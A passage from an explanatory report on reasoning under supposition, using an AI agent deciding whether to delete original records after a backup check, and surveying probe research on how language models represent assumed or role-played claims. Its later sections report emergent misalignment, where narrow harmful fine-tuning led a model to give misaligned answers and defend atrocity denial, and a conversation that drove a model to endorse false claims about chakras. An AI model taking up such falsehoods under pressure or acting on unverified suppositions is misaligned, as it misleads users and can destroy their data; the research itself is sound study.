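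Their example is Alice, who works in an office and supposes that the fire alarm goes off. She thinks that the probability of a fire is 0.005, that the alarm detects 98% of fires, and that it goes off 15% of the time when there is no fire. If she supposes the alarm indicatively, her credence in a fire rises to 0.032 and her credence in an evacuation rises from 0.16 to 0.98. If she supposes it subjunctively, her credence in an evacuation still rises to 0.98, but her credence in a fire stays at 0.005, because an alarm that someone has set off by hand isn't evidence of a fire.

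The model for the backup has one arrow, from the state of the copy to the result of the check. Removing this arrow and setting the result to "pass" leaves the probability that the copy is intact at 0.6, without anyone having to decide which world is closest. The account also covers partial suppositions, such as "suppose the check has very probably passed". If the agent indicatively supposes a pass with probability 0.9, its credence that the copy is intact becomes 0.9 × 0.86, or about 0.77, which is just too low for deletion even within the supposition. Philosophers had no agreed rule for partial subjunctive suppositions. Gebharter and colleagues propose one, but leave open how it compares with existing rivals.

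The theory's main limit is that the reasoner must already have a causal model, and the answer is only as good as that model. For example, some verification tools repair damaged files as they check them. An agent that doesn't know whether its tool does this can't tell whether its model should include an arrow from the check to the copy, and the theory gives no way to find out.

### Supposing what one has ruled out

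If the check has run and failed, the agent's credence in a pass is 0, so conditionalizing on a pass would require dividing by zero. Imaging still works, and moves all the probability from the second world to the third, so if the check had passed, it would have missed the damage. This is why the administrator would naturally switch to "suppose it *had* passed".

But people sometimes make indicative suppositions against things they are sure of. A person who is convinced that Oswald killed Kennedy still accepts that if he didn't, someone else did. Arló Costa, in *Hypothetical revision and matter-of-fact supposition*, explains this by dividing what people are sure of into two layers. They *expect* that Oswald was the killer, and give this a probability of 1, but can still suppose otherwise. They are *certain* that somebody killed Kennedy, and keep this fixed under any indicative supposition.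 (Arló Costa, following the philosopher James Joyce, calls such suppositions matter-of-fact.)

Something can have a probability of 1 without being certain. Suppose someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The probability that it never does is 0, but an endless run of tails is possible, so a reasonable person expects the flipping to stop without being certain that it will. To deal with such cases, Arló Costa takes the probability of X given A as basic instead of defining it by division, so it can have a value even if A has a probability of 0.

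On this account, supposing differs from learning. Someone who receives new evidence may reject it, but supposing something means reasoning as if it were so. A supposition also stays in force when others follow. An agent that had learned from a log that the check passed might doubt the log if it then learned that records were missing. But if the administrator adds, "and suppose that a customer's records turn out to be missing from the copy", the agent should keep supposing that the check passed and conclude that the check missed something. AGM revision allows a later supposition to overturn an earlier one, which is one reason Arló Costa thinks it is the wrong theory of supposing. Isaac Levi, another critic of AGM, thought instead that it works better for suppositions than for real changes of belief.

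Arló Costa's model breaks down when a supposition contradicts a certainty. "If nobody killed Kennedy, then Johnson didn't become president" sounds absurd because everyone knows that Johnson did. People asked to suppose something they are certain is false tend to answer with something like "then I'm the Pope", and the model's result is also incoherent. This may describe how people react, but it gives an agent no useful answer. Supposing that a failed check passed causes this problem if the agent treats the failure as a certainty, but not if it treats it as an expectation.

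### Supposing without pretending to believe

Many philosophers describe supposing as a kind of temporary belief. On the standard analysis, as Swanson calls it in *A Friendly Amendment to the Standard Analysis of Supposition*, a person who supposes something temporarily adds it to the propositions they accept, and then reasons as if they believed it. ("Accept" here means, in Stalnaker's broad sense, to treat something as true for some reason.) The idea goes back to a footnote by Frank Ramsey, who wrote that two people arguing about "If p will q?" add p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge.

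The trouble comes from sentences like "It's raining and I don't believe it", which are named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. Such a sentence may well be true and is easy to suppose, but nobody can coherently believe it. Swanson imagines someone deciding whether to look for an umbrella. They reason that if it is raining and they don't accept that it is, they won't look for the umbrella and will get wet. Someone who merely pretended to believe it was raining would get the umbrella.

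Chalmers and Hájek show in *Ramsey + Moore = God* what follows from confusing the two. They take the test for accepting "if p, then q" to be whether a person who came to accept p would also accept q. A rational person who accepts p will, on considering the question, also accept "I believe p". Such a person should therefore accept "if p, then I believe p" for every p, and conclude that they are omniscient. By the same reasoning, the person should accept "if I believe p, then p" for every p, and conclude that they are infallible.

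Chalmers and Hájek avoid this by using conditional probability. A person can be sure that there are many truths they have never heard of, so their credence that they believe p, given p, may be low. Leitgeb (2010), in *God − Moore = Ramsey (A Reply to Chalmers and Hájek)*, agrees that the test they criticize is wrong, but argues that a test without numbers also works if it is really about supposing. He adds that conditional probability runs into similar trouble if people don't read it suppositionally. This seems right, because the mistake was to ask what the person would accept after a change of mind, and someone can make the same mistake with probabilities.

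The difference arises because people rarely learn just one thing. Lewis (1986), in a postscript to *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, gives the example "If Reagan works for the KGB, I'll never believe it". Lewis thought a KGB able to install a president could also control the news, so supposing Reagan is an agent, Lewis would probably never find out. But if he *learned* that Reagan was an agent, he would also learn that he believed it, and "I'll never believe it" would be false. Willer (2010), in *New surprises for the Ramsey test*, concludes from such examples that supposing something isn't the same as adopting a possible state of full belief. He also gives up the rule that "if p, then q" and p together always yield q. That is a major concession, but the KGB example shows why he might make it, since someone who accepts the conditional and then discovers that Reagan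 is an agent shouldn't conclude that they don't believe it.

An administrator might ask an agent, "Suppose the check has passed, but the result never reached you. What would you do?" The agent should answer that it would wait or run the check again, because it would have no evidence that the check had passed. An agent that handled suppositions by pretending to believe them would answer that it would delete the original. Pretending to believe a supposition can therefore lead to a wrong answer even when the agent takes no action.

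Swanson thinks the standard analysis is nearly right and offers an amendment. Supposing "it's raining and I don't accept that it's raining" is a harder case than the belief version of the sentence, because people can accept something without believing it. A person who supposes the harder sentence accepts that it is raining and that they don't accept that it is. But they also know what they are doing, so they accept that they *do* accept it, and therefore accept a contradiction.

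The amendment keeps these acceptances in separate compartments, according to the reasons for them. The person accepts the first two propositions in order to reason from the supposition, and accepts the third only because they have noticed themselves supposing. Since these reasons don't overlap, the person never combines the third proposition with the first two to reach a contradiction. Their earlier beliefs stay available within the supposition because they hold those beliefs partly in order to reason with them, so someone who supposes that it is raining can still use what they know about umbrellas.

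So a person's knowledge that they are supposing something is not part of the supposition, just as Van Leeuwen's knowledge that the mud was real was not part of his game. Swanson sets aside suppositions that contradict what the person already accepts, which he calls "a tough nut to crack". The amendment therefore applies when a check has not run, but not when it has failed.

### Weighing an act

To choose between acts, a person supposes each of them in turn. Decision theory expresses this in a formula for how good an act is:

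U(a) = Σ Pₐ(w) × V(w)

The expected utility of an act a is U(a) = Σ_w Pₐ(w)V(w), where V(w) is the value of world w and Pₐ(w) is the probability of w on the supposition that the person performs a. The theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility. Evidential decision theory treats the supposition as indicative and uses conditional probability, while causal decision theory treats it as subjunctive and uses imaging or something similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the causal theory treats the dependence of probabilities on an option as causal, not merely evidential.

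The theories disagree about Newcomb's problem. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1,000 in a clear box, and has put $1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that the chooser would take the closed box alone. On the indicative supposition that the chooser takes only the closed box, the million is almost certainly there, and the expected gain is $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both boxes. But the predictor has already filled the boxes, so on the subjunctive supposition, the million is equally likely to be there whatever the chooser does, and taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more. Causal theorists accuse their opponents of choosing acts because they are evidence of good outcomes, even when the acts do nothing to cause those outcomes. The dispute also concerns subjunctive supposition itself. Gallow argues in *Decision and Foreknowledge* that some supposed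 counterexamples to causal decision theory are really problems for theories of how to suppose things subjunctively.

An agent could make a crude version of the mistake that causal theorists complain about. Say it knows from its logs that 98% of its past deletions left an intact copy behind. It might suppose that it deletes the original, infer that the copy is probably intact, and delete the original. A causal theorist would object that deleting the original doesn't make the copy intact. A careful evidentialist would also reject the inference. The past deletions went well because a check had passed each time, and the agent knows that no check has run this time, so deleting now would be no evidence that the copy is intact.

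The theories agree about the backup, and the earlier numbers are enough to work out the decision. Let deleting the original be worth 1 if the copy is intact and −4 if it is corrupt, and let waiting be worth 0. These values give the threshold of 0.8. Deleting now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−4) = −1, so waiting is better. Running the check and deleting only if it passes is the best of the three options, with an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.2, ignoring the resources the check uses. To find this option, the agent has to suppose that the check passes and see that deletion would then be worthwhile. Until the check has run, the agent should use the 0.86 only to help it decide to run the check.

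## What may be carried out of a supposition

An agent that supposes the check passed is not yet allowed to delete anything, but it has learned that deletion would be safe if the check passed. In the 1930s, logicians worked out how to keep such a result after dropping the supposition. Their method suggests a rule for when an agent may act.

### Opening and closing a supposition

In his 1926 seminars, the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz pointed out that mathematicians make arbitrary assumptions and see where these lead, whereas the formal logic of the time derived everything from axioms. He wondered whether a logical theory could work the mathematicians' way and still yield the same theorems. According to Hazen and Pelletier's *Gentzen and Jaśkowski Natural Deduction* (2014), Stanisław Jaśkowski presented an answer the following year but published it in full only in 1934, when Gerhard Gentzen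 independently published another. Logicians call such systems natural deduction.

Jaśkowski drew a box around part of a proof. The first line in the box is a supposition, and the reasoner may use it on the lines below, along with any line copied in from outside. When the reasoner closes the box, which is called discharging the supposition, the lines inside become unusable. The reasoner then writes a new line outside the box, usually a conditional with the supposition as its "if" part and the last line of the box as its "then" part. Frederic Fitch popularized the method in his 1952 textbook, drawing only the left side of each box.

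Hazen and Pelletier mention that teachers often explain discharge to students by saying that the reasoner pretends to believe the supposition inside the box and is honest again after it. They doubt that this pretense has much to do with deduction. In their view, someone who closes a box has inspected an argument from a hypothesis they don't believe and has come to believe that the argument is valid.

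Patrick Suppes (1957) replaced boxes with a label beside each line listing the suppositions that line depends on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction* gives an eight-line proof in his format. The first three lines are suppositions, each labelled with its own number. The fourth follows from the first and third, so its label is {1, 3}, and the fifth depends on all three. Each of the last three lines discharges one supposition, so the theorem on the last line has an empty label.

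An assumption label is a record, attached to a statement, of the suppositions that the statement depends on. The backup example is shown below in Suppes's format. In it, "safe" means "allowed by the company's rules", so the example needs no probabilities.

| Line | Label | Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | { } | If the check has passed, the copy meets the company's standard. | Known |
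| 2 | { } | If the copy meets the standard, deletion is safe. | Known |
| 3 | {check passed} | The check has passed. | Supposed |
| 4 | {check passed} | The copy meets the standard. | Lines 1 and 3 |
| 5 | {check passed} | Deletion is safe. | Lines 2 and 4 |
| 6 | { } | If the check has passed, deletion is safe. | Discharging line 3 |

The agent can keep line 6 indefinitely, but it may not use line 5 after the supposition ends. If the check later runs and the agent reads "pass" in the log, it adds "the check has passed" as an observation with an empty label. This observation and line 6 together imply "deletion is safe", also with an empty label, so the agent may now delete the original.

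Labels suit agents better than boxes in one respect: they let an agent keep what it observes while reasoning under a supposition. Say the agent lists the folders on the old server during that reasoning and finds one that nobody has copied. In Jaśkowski's system, the line recording this finding would be inside the box, and the agent would lose it on closing the box. With labels, the line has an empty label because it doesn't depend on the supposition, so the agent can go on using it. The agent should do so, because an uncopied folder means that line 2 is false.

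### Labels and contexts in computing

A truth maintenance system records which statements follow from which, while a separate program, the problem solver, does the reasoning. Systems before *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) marked each statement as believed or not believed, so they could describe only one consistent state of affairs at a time. This limit frustrated de Kleer, who worked on problems such as finding faults in electronic circuits, where a program assumes that every component works and looks for the assumptions that the measurements contradict. His system labels each statement with the sets of assumptions under which it holds.

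An agent with such a system could store both "deletion is safe" under {check passed} and "copy the records again" under {check failed}. Because the two assumptions contradict each other, the system would record the pair as what de Kleer calls a nogood, and no conclusion could rest on both. Both entries would remain available, each under its own assumption.

A statement can have more than one set in its label. If a second full backup would also make deletion safe, the label of "deletion is safe" contains both {check passed} and {second backup exists}. The system drops any set that contains a smaller one. Once the agent has actually read "pass" in the log, "the check has passed" holds under the empty set of assumptions. The system therefore drops {check passed} from that statement's label and makes the same change to the label of "deletion is safe", without the problem solver repeating any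 reasoning.

If the check fails, {check passed} becomes a nogood. Unless there is a second backup, the label of "deletion is safe" then contains no sets. De Kleer calls this an empty label, and it means that the statement holds under no consistent assumptions. This report uses "empty label" in Suppes's sense, for a statement that depends on no suppositions. De Kleer gives such a statement a label containing one set, the empty set. A programmer who confused the two meanings could build an agent that deletes the original because the check failed.

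*A Unifying Logical Framework for Reason Maintenance* (Fehrer, 1996) describes systems like de Kleer's in a logic where every formula has a label, so their resemblance to Suppes's proofs is more than superficial.

*Notes on Formalizing Context* (McCarthy, 1993) treats contexts as objects that a program can refer to, and writes ist(c, p) for "proposition p is true in context c". A program can enter a context, reason with what holds there, and leave with the statement that its conclusion is true in that context. This generalizes discharge and works better for stories and role-play, because turning a story into a conditional would require the agent to put everything the story takes for granted into the "if" part. The agent only needs a name for the story to write ist(story, "the database is gone"), which implies nothing about any real database.

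To get more than that out of a context, a program needs a lifting formula. *Formalizing Context (Expanded Notes)* (McCarthy and Buvac, 1997) uses this term for a formula that relates what is true in an inner context to what is true in the outer one. For example, a lifting formula might state that any command with correct syntax on a practice server also has correct syntax on the real one. This formula would let an agent carry over what it learned about syntax, but not the fact that the practice server's disk is empty. Somebody has to write each formula and have a good reason for it.

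### The empty-label rule

These ideas suggest that an agent should take a real action only if its reasons, taken together, have an empty label, meaning that no statement it relies on still depends on a supposition. This rule combines the ideas above and is not a published theorem. Suppes's and de Kleer's labels govern what a person or program may conclude, and the rule extends them to what an agent may do.

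The rule guarantees that a statement with an empty label follows only from what the agent actually knows or believes, as long as three conditions hold. Every supposition must get a label when it enters, every conclusion must inherit the labels of all the statements used to reach it, and a supposition may leave a label only when a valid discharge moves it into the "if" part of a conditional or an observation replaces it. The agent may still act on a false belief or without permission, because labels don't record whether a belief is true or an act is authorized.

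### The fatalist in the air raid

The word "valid" in the third condition matters, as a well-known argument for fatalism shows. Stalnaker (1975), in *Indicative Conditionals*, takes it from Michael Dummett. During an air raid in wartime Britain, someone reasons as follows:

1. Either I will be killed in this raid or I won't.
2. Suppose I will. Then I will be killed even if I take precautions, so precautions are ineffective.
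3. Suppose I won't. Then I won't be killed even if I take no precautions, so precautions are unnecessary.
4. Either way, precautions are pointless.

A person who believes this stays out of the shelter. An agent could make the same mistake by reasoning that the records will either survive the migration or be lost. If they will survive, they will survive without a check, and if they will be lost, they will be lost even with one, so the agent would conclude that it might as well skip the check.

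Labels would not stop this argument. "Precautions are ineffective" depends on {killed} and "precautions are unnecessary" depends on {not killed}, but the last step is a proof by cases, which is a standard way to discharge two suppositions at once. If one of the two cases must hold and the conclusion follows from each, the conclusion depends on neither supposition. The fatalist's conclusion would therefore get an empty label, and the rule would let the agent act on it.

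The mistake must come earlier. Hazen and Pelletier explain that an argument by cases relies on each case *validly* implying the conclusion. Stalnaker thinks the fatalist's two smaller arguments are not valid, only what he calls reasonable inferences. In a reasonable inference, anyone who accepts the premise in a context where it is appropriate is committed to the conclusion.

The difference arises because, according to Stalnaker, people who use "if" in the indicative carry over whatever they are taking for granted. For example, if they have established that the murderer used an ice pick, they will accept that if the butler did it, he used an ice pick. Similarly, someone who takes it for granted that they will be killed in a raid has stopped considering any possibility in which they live, so they must accept that they will be killed even if they go to the shelter. But this doesn't follow from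 the mere fact that they will be killed, because they might be killed in the street in a raid they would have survived in the shelter. Stalnaker's diagnosis is that the fatalist draws each conclusion legitimately in its own context, then illegitimately takes both out of those contexts and combines them.

Suppose, for example, that 10% of the people in the street will be killed and 1% of those in the shelter, so the shelter reduces the risk by nine tenths. This difference disappears if we look separately at the people who will be killed and those who will survive, because the chance of being killed is 100% in both places for the first group and 0% in both places for the second.

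Djordjevic (2020), in *Assumptions, Hypotheses, and Antecedents*, thinks the fatalist confuses two ways of supposing something. In his terms, we make a hypothesis when we suppose that something is true, and an assumption when we also refuse to consider anything else (a narrower sense than in "assumption label"). If "I will be killed" is a hypothesis, it doesn't follow that I will be killed even if I take precautions. If it is an assumption, this does follow, but proof by cases no longer works. Someone who assumes rain may say that it must rain, and someone who assumes dry weather may say that it can't, but "either it will rain or it won't" doesn't imply that either outcome is necessary. The fatalist's argument seems good only to someone who switches between the two readings partway through.

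The two diagnoses largely agree, as Djordjevic himself says. He thinks his own covers more cases, because Stalnaker's reasonable inference applies only when the "if" part is still an open possibility. Djordjevic's distinction also explains what is wrong with arguing, years after the raid, that a man killed in it would have died even if he had taken precautions.

If an agent reached a conclusion by treating a supposition as settled, it can't use an argument by cases to drop the supposition and keep the conclusion. It may keep the conditional "if it is settled that the records will be lost, a check is pointless", which is true but gives it no reason to skip the check.

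### Supposing the act itself

An agent can deliberate under the empty-label rule by discharging the suppositions it makes about its own actions. To decide whether to delete the original, it has to suppose that it does, so everything it works out about the consequences depends on {I delete}. It can then discharge that supposition and keep the conditionals "if I delete now and the copy is corrupt, the records are gone" and "if I wait, they are still there". Both have empty labels, and so does the comparison between them.

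The rule prevents an agent from justifying an act by supposing it has already been done. Say the agent reasons, "Suppose I delete the original tonight. By tomorrow nobody will be using it, so nobody will miss it, so deletion is safe." This conclusion still depends on {I delete}. The agent can keep only the conditional that if it deletes the original tonight, nobody will be using it tomorrow. That would be true even if the deletion were a disaster, so it doesn't show that deletion is safe.

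The same applies to plans with several steps. When an agent plans to copy the records, check them and delete the original, its reason for deleting the original depends on {check passed}. That label stays until the check actually passes, even if the agent has written the plan down or reached the third step.

### Suppositions inside suppositions

An agent can also suppose that the check has passed and, within that supposition, suppose that the new server's disk fails next week. Its conclusions then depend on both suppositions. If it discharges only the second, the result still depends on {check passed}, and the agent must not act on it.

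In classical logic, a reasoner can discharge such suppositions one at a time, from the inside out. Djordjevic warns that this doesn't always work for "if" as people ordinarily use it. The safe way is to discharge them all at once, in a single conditional whose if-clause joins them with "and".

A conditional that someone accepts inside a supposition may be one they should reject outside it. Carter gives an example in *A Suppositional Theory of Conditionals*. Ada is drinking red wine. It doesn't follow that if she were eating fish, she would be drinking red wine with it, because she might have chosen white. But if we *suppose* that Ada were drinking red wine, it does seem to follow. Like Arló Costa, Carter holds that a supposition stays in force when others are added, so we are still supposing that Ada is drinking red wine when we go on to suppose that she is eating fish.

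Djordjevic discusses a famous case of this that Vann McGee published in 1985. Before the 1980 American presidential election, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People had good reason to believe that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan, it would be Anderson. They also had good reason to believe that a Republican would win. But they had no reason to believe that if it wasn't Reagan, it would be Anderson, since Carter was much more likely to win than Anderson. McGee concluded that q doesn't always follow from "if p, then q" and p. Djordjevic defends the rule and argues that the first conditional seems true only because people who suppose a Republican victory stop considering Carter.

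An agent could lose data this way. Suppose it has a new backup copy that is almost certainly good and an old tape that is probably unreadable. It accepts that if at least one backup is good, then if the new copy is bad, the tape is good. It also believes that at least one backup is good, so it concludes that if the new copy is bad, the tape is good. Then the new copy fails its check, and the agent deletes the original, relying on the tape. But the new copy was its only real reason to believe that there was a good backup. Whether McGee or Djordjevic is right, the agent can avoid the problem by using a single conditional: "If at least one backup is good *and* the new copy is bad, the tape is good." After the check fails, the agent can't apply this conditional until it has established that at least one backup is still good.

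### Acts that a supposition suggests

Sometimes a supposition should lead to a real act, as when an agent supposes that the copy is corrupt and therefore runs the check. The rule allows this even if the agent would never have thought of the check without the supposition, because a label records only what a conclusion depends on. The agent's reasons are that the copy *may* be corrupt, that deletion would be a disaster if it is, and that the check would probably reveal this with little effort. None of these depends on a supposition. But if the agent told customers that their records were damaged, it would be relying on the claim that the copy *is* corrupt, which it has only supposed.

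Acceptance in Bratman's sense is less straightforward. An agent that accepts, until the check has run, that the copy is damaged may be acting on a premise it doesn't believe, which the rule seems to forbid. But it adopts this policy because it believes that trusting a bad copy is worse than distrusting a good one, and that belief has an empty label.

The rule doesn't help with ambiguous instructions. If an administrator writes, "Assume the check has passed and delete the original," they may be ordering the agent to delete it without a check. The agent then has a reason that doesn't depend on the supposition, because someone in charge told it to delete the original. But the administrator may instead be describing an exercise, in which case the agent should delete nothing. Since deletion is irreversible, the agent should ask which they meant.

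### Premises without labels

De Kleer's system computes labels only from the inferences the problem solver reports. If the problem solver uses an assumption without reporting it, the conclusion's label will omit it. A language model writes ordinary text and usually doesn't report its inferences in this form. If the harness drops the word "suppose" when it shortens the conversation, "the backup check has passed" will look like a fact that depends on no assumptions. The agent can then delete the only good copy of the records even if it reasons correctly and follows the rule.

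The rule is meant for things the agent adopts without believing them. It shouldn't cover every assumption the agent relies on. Even a real "pass" in the log is useful only if the log is genuine and the check ran on the right folder. If the agent had to label assumptions like these as suppositions, no label would ever be empty and the agent could never act.

Beliefs about the frame are the hardest to classify. Suppose someone tells an agent that both servers are practice copies. If the agent believes this, the claim gets an empty label, and the rule allows the agent to delete real records. If the agent treats the claim as a supposition until it has evidence, the rule stops the deletion, but the agent will also refuse to delete anything on a genuine practice server until it can confirm what the server is.

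## How models represent what they are asked to assume

A language model may keep track of which statements are only assumptions, even though it doesn't label each one in its text. If it does, there should be some sign of this in its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Most research so far has looked for a related difference, between what a model outputs and what it represents as true.

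### Reading a truth probe

A truth probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to separate true statements from false ones. To build one, researchers give the model hundreds of short statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and record its activations at the last token of each. In Llama 3.1 8B, one layer produces 4,096 numbers per token. The researchers then find a weight for each number so that true statements tend to get high scores and false ones low scores:

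score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far along it a statement's activations lie. A cruder method sets w to the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones. With either method, the probe can score new statements without anyone asking the model about them.

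It is less clear what the direction represents. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which introduced a widely used set of training statements, distinguishes true statements from those likely to appear in text, but not from those that are uncontroversial or widely believed. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes what models encode as "consistency with the majority of examples in the training data". There may also be more than one truth direction. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) summarizes a view that some are general and others apply only to one subject.

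For suppositions, the effect of context matters more. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested this effect by putting a premise such as "Four children are playing in some water" before a hypothesis such as "The children are wet", and telling the model whether the premise was correct. The hypothesis's score generally responded to the premise, but it often also changed when the premise was irrelevant or consisted of random characters, which should not have affected it. Moving the premise's activations along the truth direction also moved the hypothesis's score, so the models probably use this direction when they draw inferences. The models were small, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and are now old.

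This makes a probe's score hard to interpret during a supposition. If an administrator asks an agent to suppose that the backup check has passed, the probe's score for "deletion is safe" *should* rise, because deletion is more likely to be safe if the check has passed. A high score could therefore mean either that the agent is reasoning correctly from the supposition or that it has mistaken the supposition for a fact. Telling these apart would require checking whether the score falls again when the supposition ends.

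### Fifteen historical characters

Role-play allows a cleaner test, because a character can hold beliefs that the model has good reason to reject. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 characters from the past. Ten were real people, including Charles Darwin and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Most experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, with some repeated on the smaller Qwen 3 8B.

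Each character had 120 false statements they would have believed and 120 they would have rejected, on matching topics. Darwin, for example, would have believed that "the luminiferous aether transmits light waves". Both sets are false, so if a role-play raises only the first set's scores, it hasn't simply made the model more tolerant of falsehoods.

Sturgeon and colleagues brought out the characters in four ways:

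- A system prompt described the person, their era and what they could know.
- Up to 32 questions and answers in the context gave biographical details in the first person, without a name.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers written in character.
- Open Character Training first taught the model to prefer answers that fit a short description of the character's outlook over its own usual answers. It then trained the model on self-descriptions in character.

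They compared these with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. After Llama was trained on examples of bad medical advice, 6% of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with none before.

Llama's role-play was outwardly convincing under the system prompt, where it passed every identity check, and after fine-tuning, where it passed 98.4%. With the 32 biographical details, it passed only 50.4%. To test how committed the models were, Sturgeon and colleagues presented a false claim as the model's own statement and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a second test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table shows the results for Llama, on a scale where 0 is the average probe score for false statements and 1 is the average for true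 ones.

| Training | Movement of false claims towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 or +0.20, depending on the layer | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The probe figures for Open Character Training measure how much further the believed falsehoods moved than the matched ones, so they aren't strictly comparable with the figures for the other two methods. On the same relative measure, fine-tuning scored −0.03 at the layer where Open Character Training scored +0.20. The order was the same in Qwen, with movements of +0.04, +0.09 and +0.15.

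Sturgeon and colleagues call role-play shallow when it comes from prompting, in-context examples or ordinary fine-tuning, because it changes what the model says much more than what it represents as true. After fine-tuning, Llama's average score was 0.43 for the character's false beliefs and 0.86 for truths the character knew, and the score for false beliefs was nearly as high before training. The model often withdrew a claim while staying in the role. For example, it could keep talking as Darwin after withdrawing the claim that the aether exists. The children at Leslie's tea party similarly played along without coming to believe that there was tea in the cups.

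### What the character would say

The two sets of falsehoods also show that the model's activations reflect the role. Under a system prompt, the original probe's raw scores fell for nearly all statements, including plain truths. At one layer, scores fell by 1.88 for the matched falsehoods but by only 0.91 for the falsehoods the character would have believed. Sturgeon and colleagues call this difference a protection gap, and they found it in all 15 characters under prompting.

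They also trained a second probe to distinguish the character's false beliefs from the matched falsehoods, and it was right 95.2% of the time. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (the cosine of the angle between them was −0.003, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction). The model therefore seems to represent whether Darwin would say something separately from whether it is true. A quarantine needs a separation like this, but nobody has shown that the model uses this one to decide what to do.

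The protection gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of the gap in Llama has little to do with the particular character. In that model, 32 biographical details about the right person produced a gap of 0.88 in raw units, but details about the wrong people produced 0.67, and neutral facts about topics such as Antarctica produced 0.33. In Qwen, only details about the right person produced a positive gap.

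### Emergent misalignment as a contrast

Emergent misalignment changed the probe scores more than role-play did, but not equally for all subjects. The +0.28 in the table is the average for two subjects, denial of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. These moved the most of the 13 subjects tested. The average for all 13 is about +0.11, and false statements about ordinary facts moved by only +0.01. (The behavioural rates in the table cover all 13 subjects.)

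The models nevertheless defended false claims at high rates in every subject, including ordinary facts. The behavioural tests may therefore have partly measured a general reluctance to back down. That reluctance can't explain the whole result, since Llama stood by the misaligned falsehoods more often than by true statements (56% against 35%).

Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on in-character answers from Ada Lovelace, using the same settings and number of examples as for emergent misalignment. The Lovelace model defended its false claims 3.3% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the misaligned model, so the amount of training doesn't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world.

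Sturgeon and colleagues support this by showing that emergent misalignment rotated Llama's truth direction (cosine 0.58) more than fine-tuning on a character did (0.97 at one layer and 0.82 at another). But Open Character Training rotated it even further, to 0.40, so rotation is a poor measure of how far a worldview has changed. The atrocity claims still moved towards "true" when they scored the misaligned model with the original probe, which is a better argument.

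### When a conversation reverses the reading

In other experiments, from January 2026, a model's representation of what is factual reversed during a single conversation, without any further training. Researchers fitted a factuality probe to Google's Gemma 3 27B, using questions with known answers. They had found that a user could reverse an ordinary probe's output within a few exchanges by announcing that it was "opposite day" and asking for wrong answers, so the probe was evidently tracking how the model was answering as well as what was true. They therefore included opposite-day answers in the probe's training data, so that the probe would have to rely on something more stable.

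They then replayed two long conversations to the model, one about chakras (supposed energy centres in the body) and one about whether the model was conscious. By the end of each, the probe scored wrong answers on that conversation's topic above right ones. The model's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras and from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about consciousness. Its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%, and the probe still scored most of those correctly. Having a different model write the conversations made little difference.

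In a role-play where two copies of the model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth as the model took each side. That looks more like playing a part than a lasting change of belief. In the chakras conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticized its earlier answers moved the readings partway back.

Stories changed the model's readings much less than the conversations did. The readings hardly changed after the model wrote a science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model named Gemma. An explicit fictional frame may therefore limit how much assumed content affects what the model represents as true. However, there were only two stories, and they differed from the conversations in other ways too.

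### Whether the two results conflict

These findings seem to conflict, because Llama 70B kept its representation of the facts while playing Darwin, but Gemma lost it while discussing chakras. The placement of the statements doesn't explain the difference. The Gemma probe scored answers in the model's own turn, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues read their probe on statements in the user's turn. But they got similar results when they moved the statements to the model's turn. Size doesn't explain it either. The effect was larger in bigger Gemma models and nearly absent in the one with 4 billion parameters, so one would expect the representation to change more in Llama 70B, but it changed less.

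Context length probably matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the readings in the argument reversed from one turn to the next. The content of the context is a more promising explanation. Darwin's system prompt described him and his era without arguing for the aether, while the chakras conversation dealt with the claims that the researchers later tested. The claims also differed in that Gemma was less accurate to begin with on chakras and consciousness, whereas the aether is a settled matter.

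The two studies also measured different things. Under a system prompt, Llama's raw scores fell by 1.61 for truths that the character knew and by 0.91 for the character's false beliefs, so the gap between them shrank by 0.70. In Gemma, the corresponding gap fell below zero. The results may therefore be different degrees of the same effect. To test this, researchers could prompt a model to play Darwin, have it discuss the aether for twenty turns, and then read the probe.

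### Fictional claims and contrary evidence

Some sentences, including most of those in a story, are neither true nor false of the real world. Dies, Maynard and colleagues tested 21 models on two kinds of these sentences in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025). Familiar sentences came from known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." Unfamiliar ones used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

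Dies and colleagues put 100 of these sentences in front of a true statement and asked models whether it was true. The retraction rate is the share of true statements that a model accepted without the extra sentences but no longer accepted with them. For statements about cities, the median rate was 27% after familiar fiction and just over 50% after invented places. For word definitions, it was 34% after fiction and 49% or 67% after invented words, depending on how the researchers had built them.

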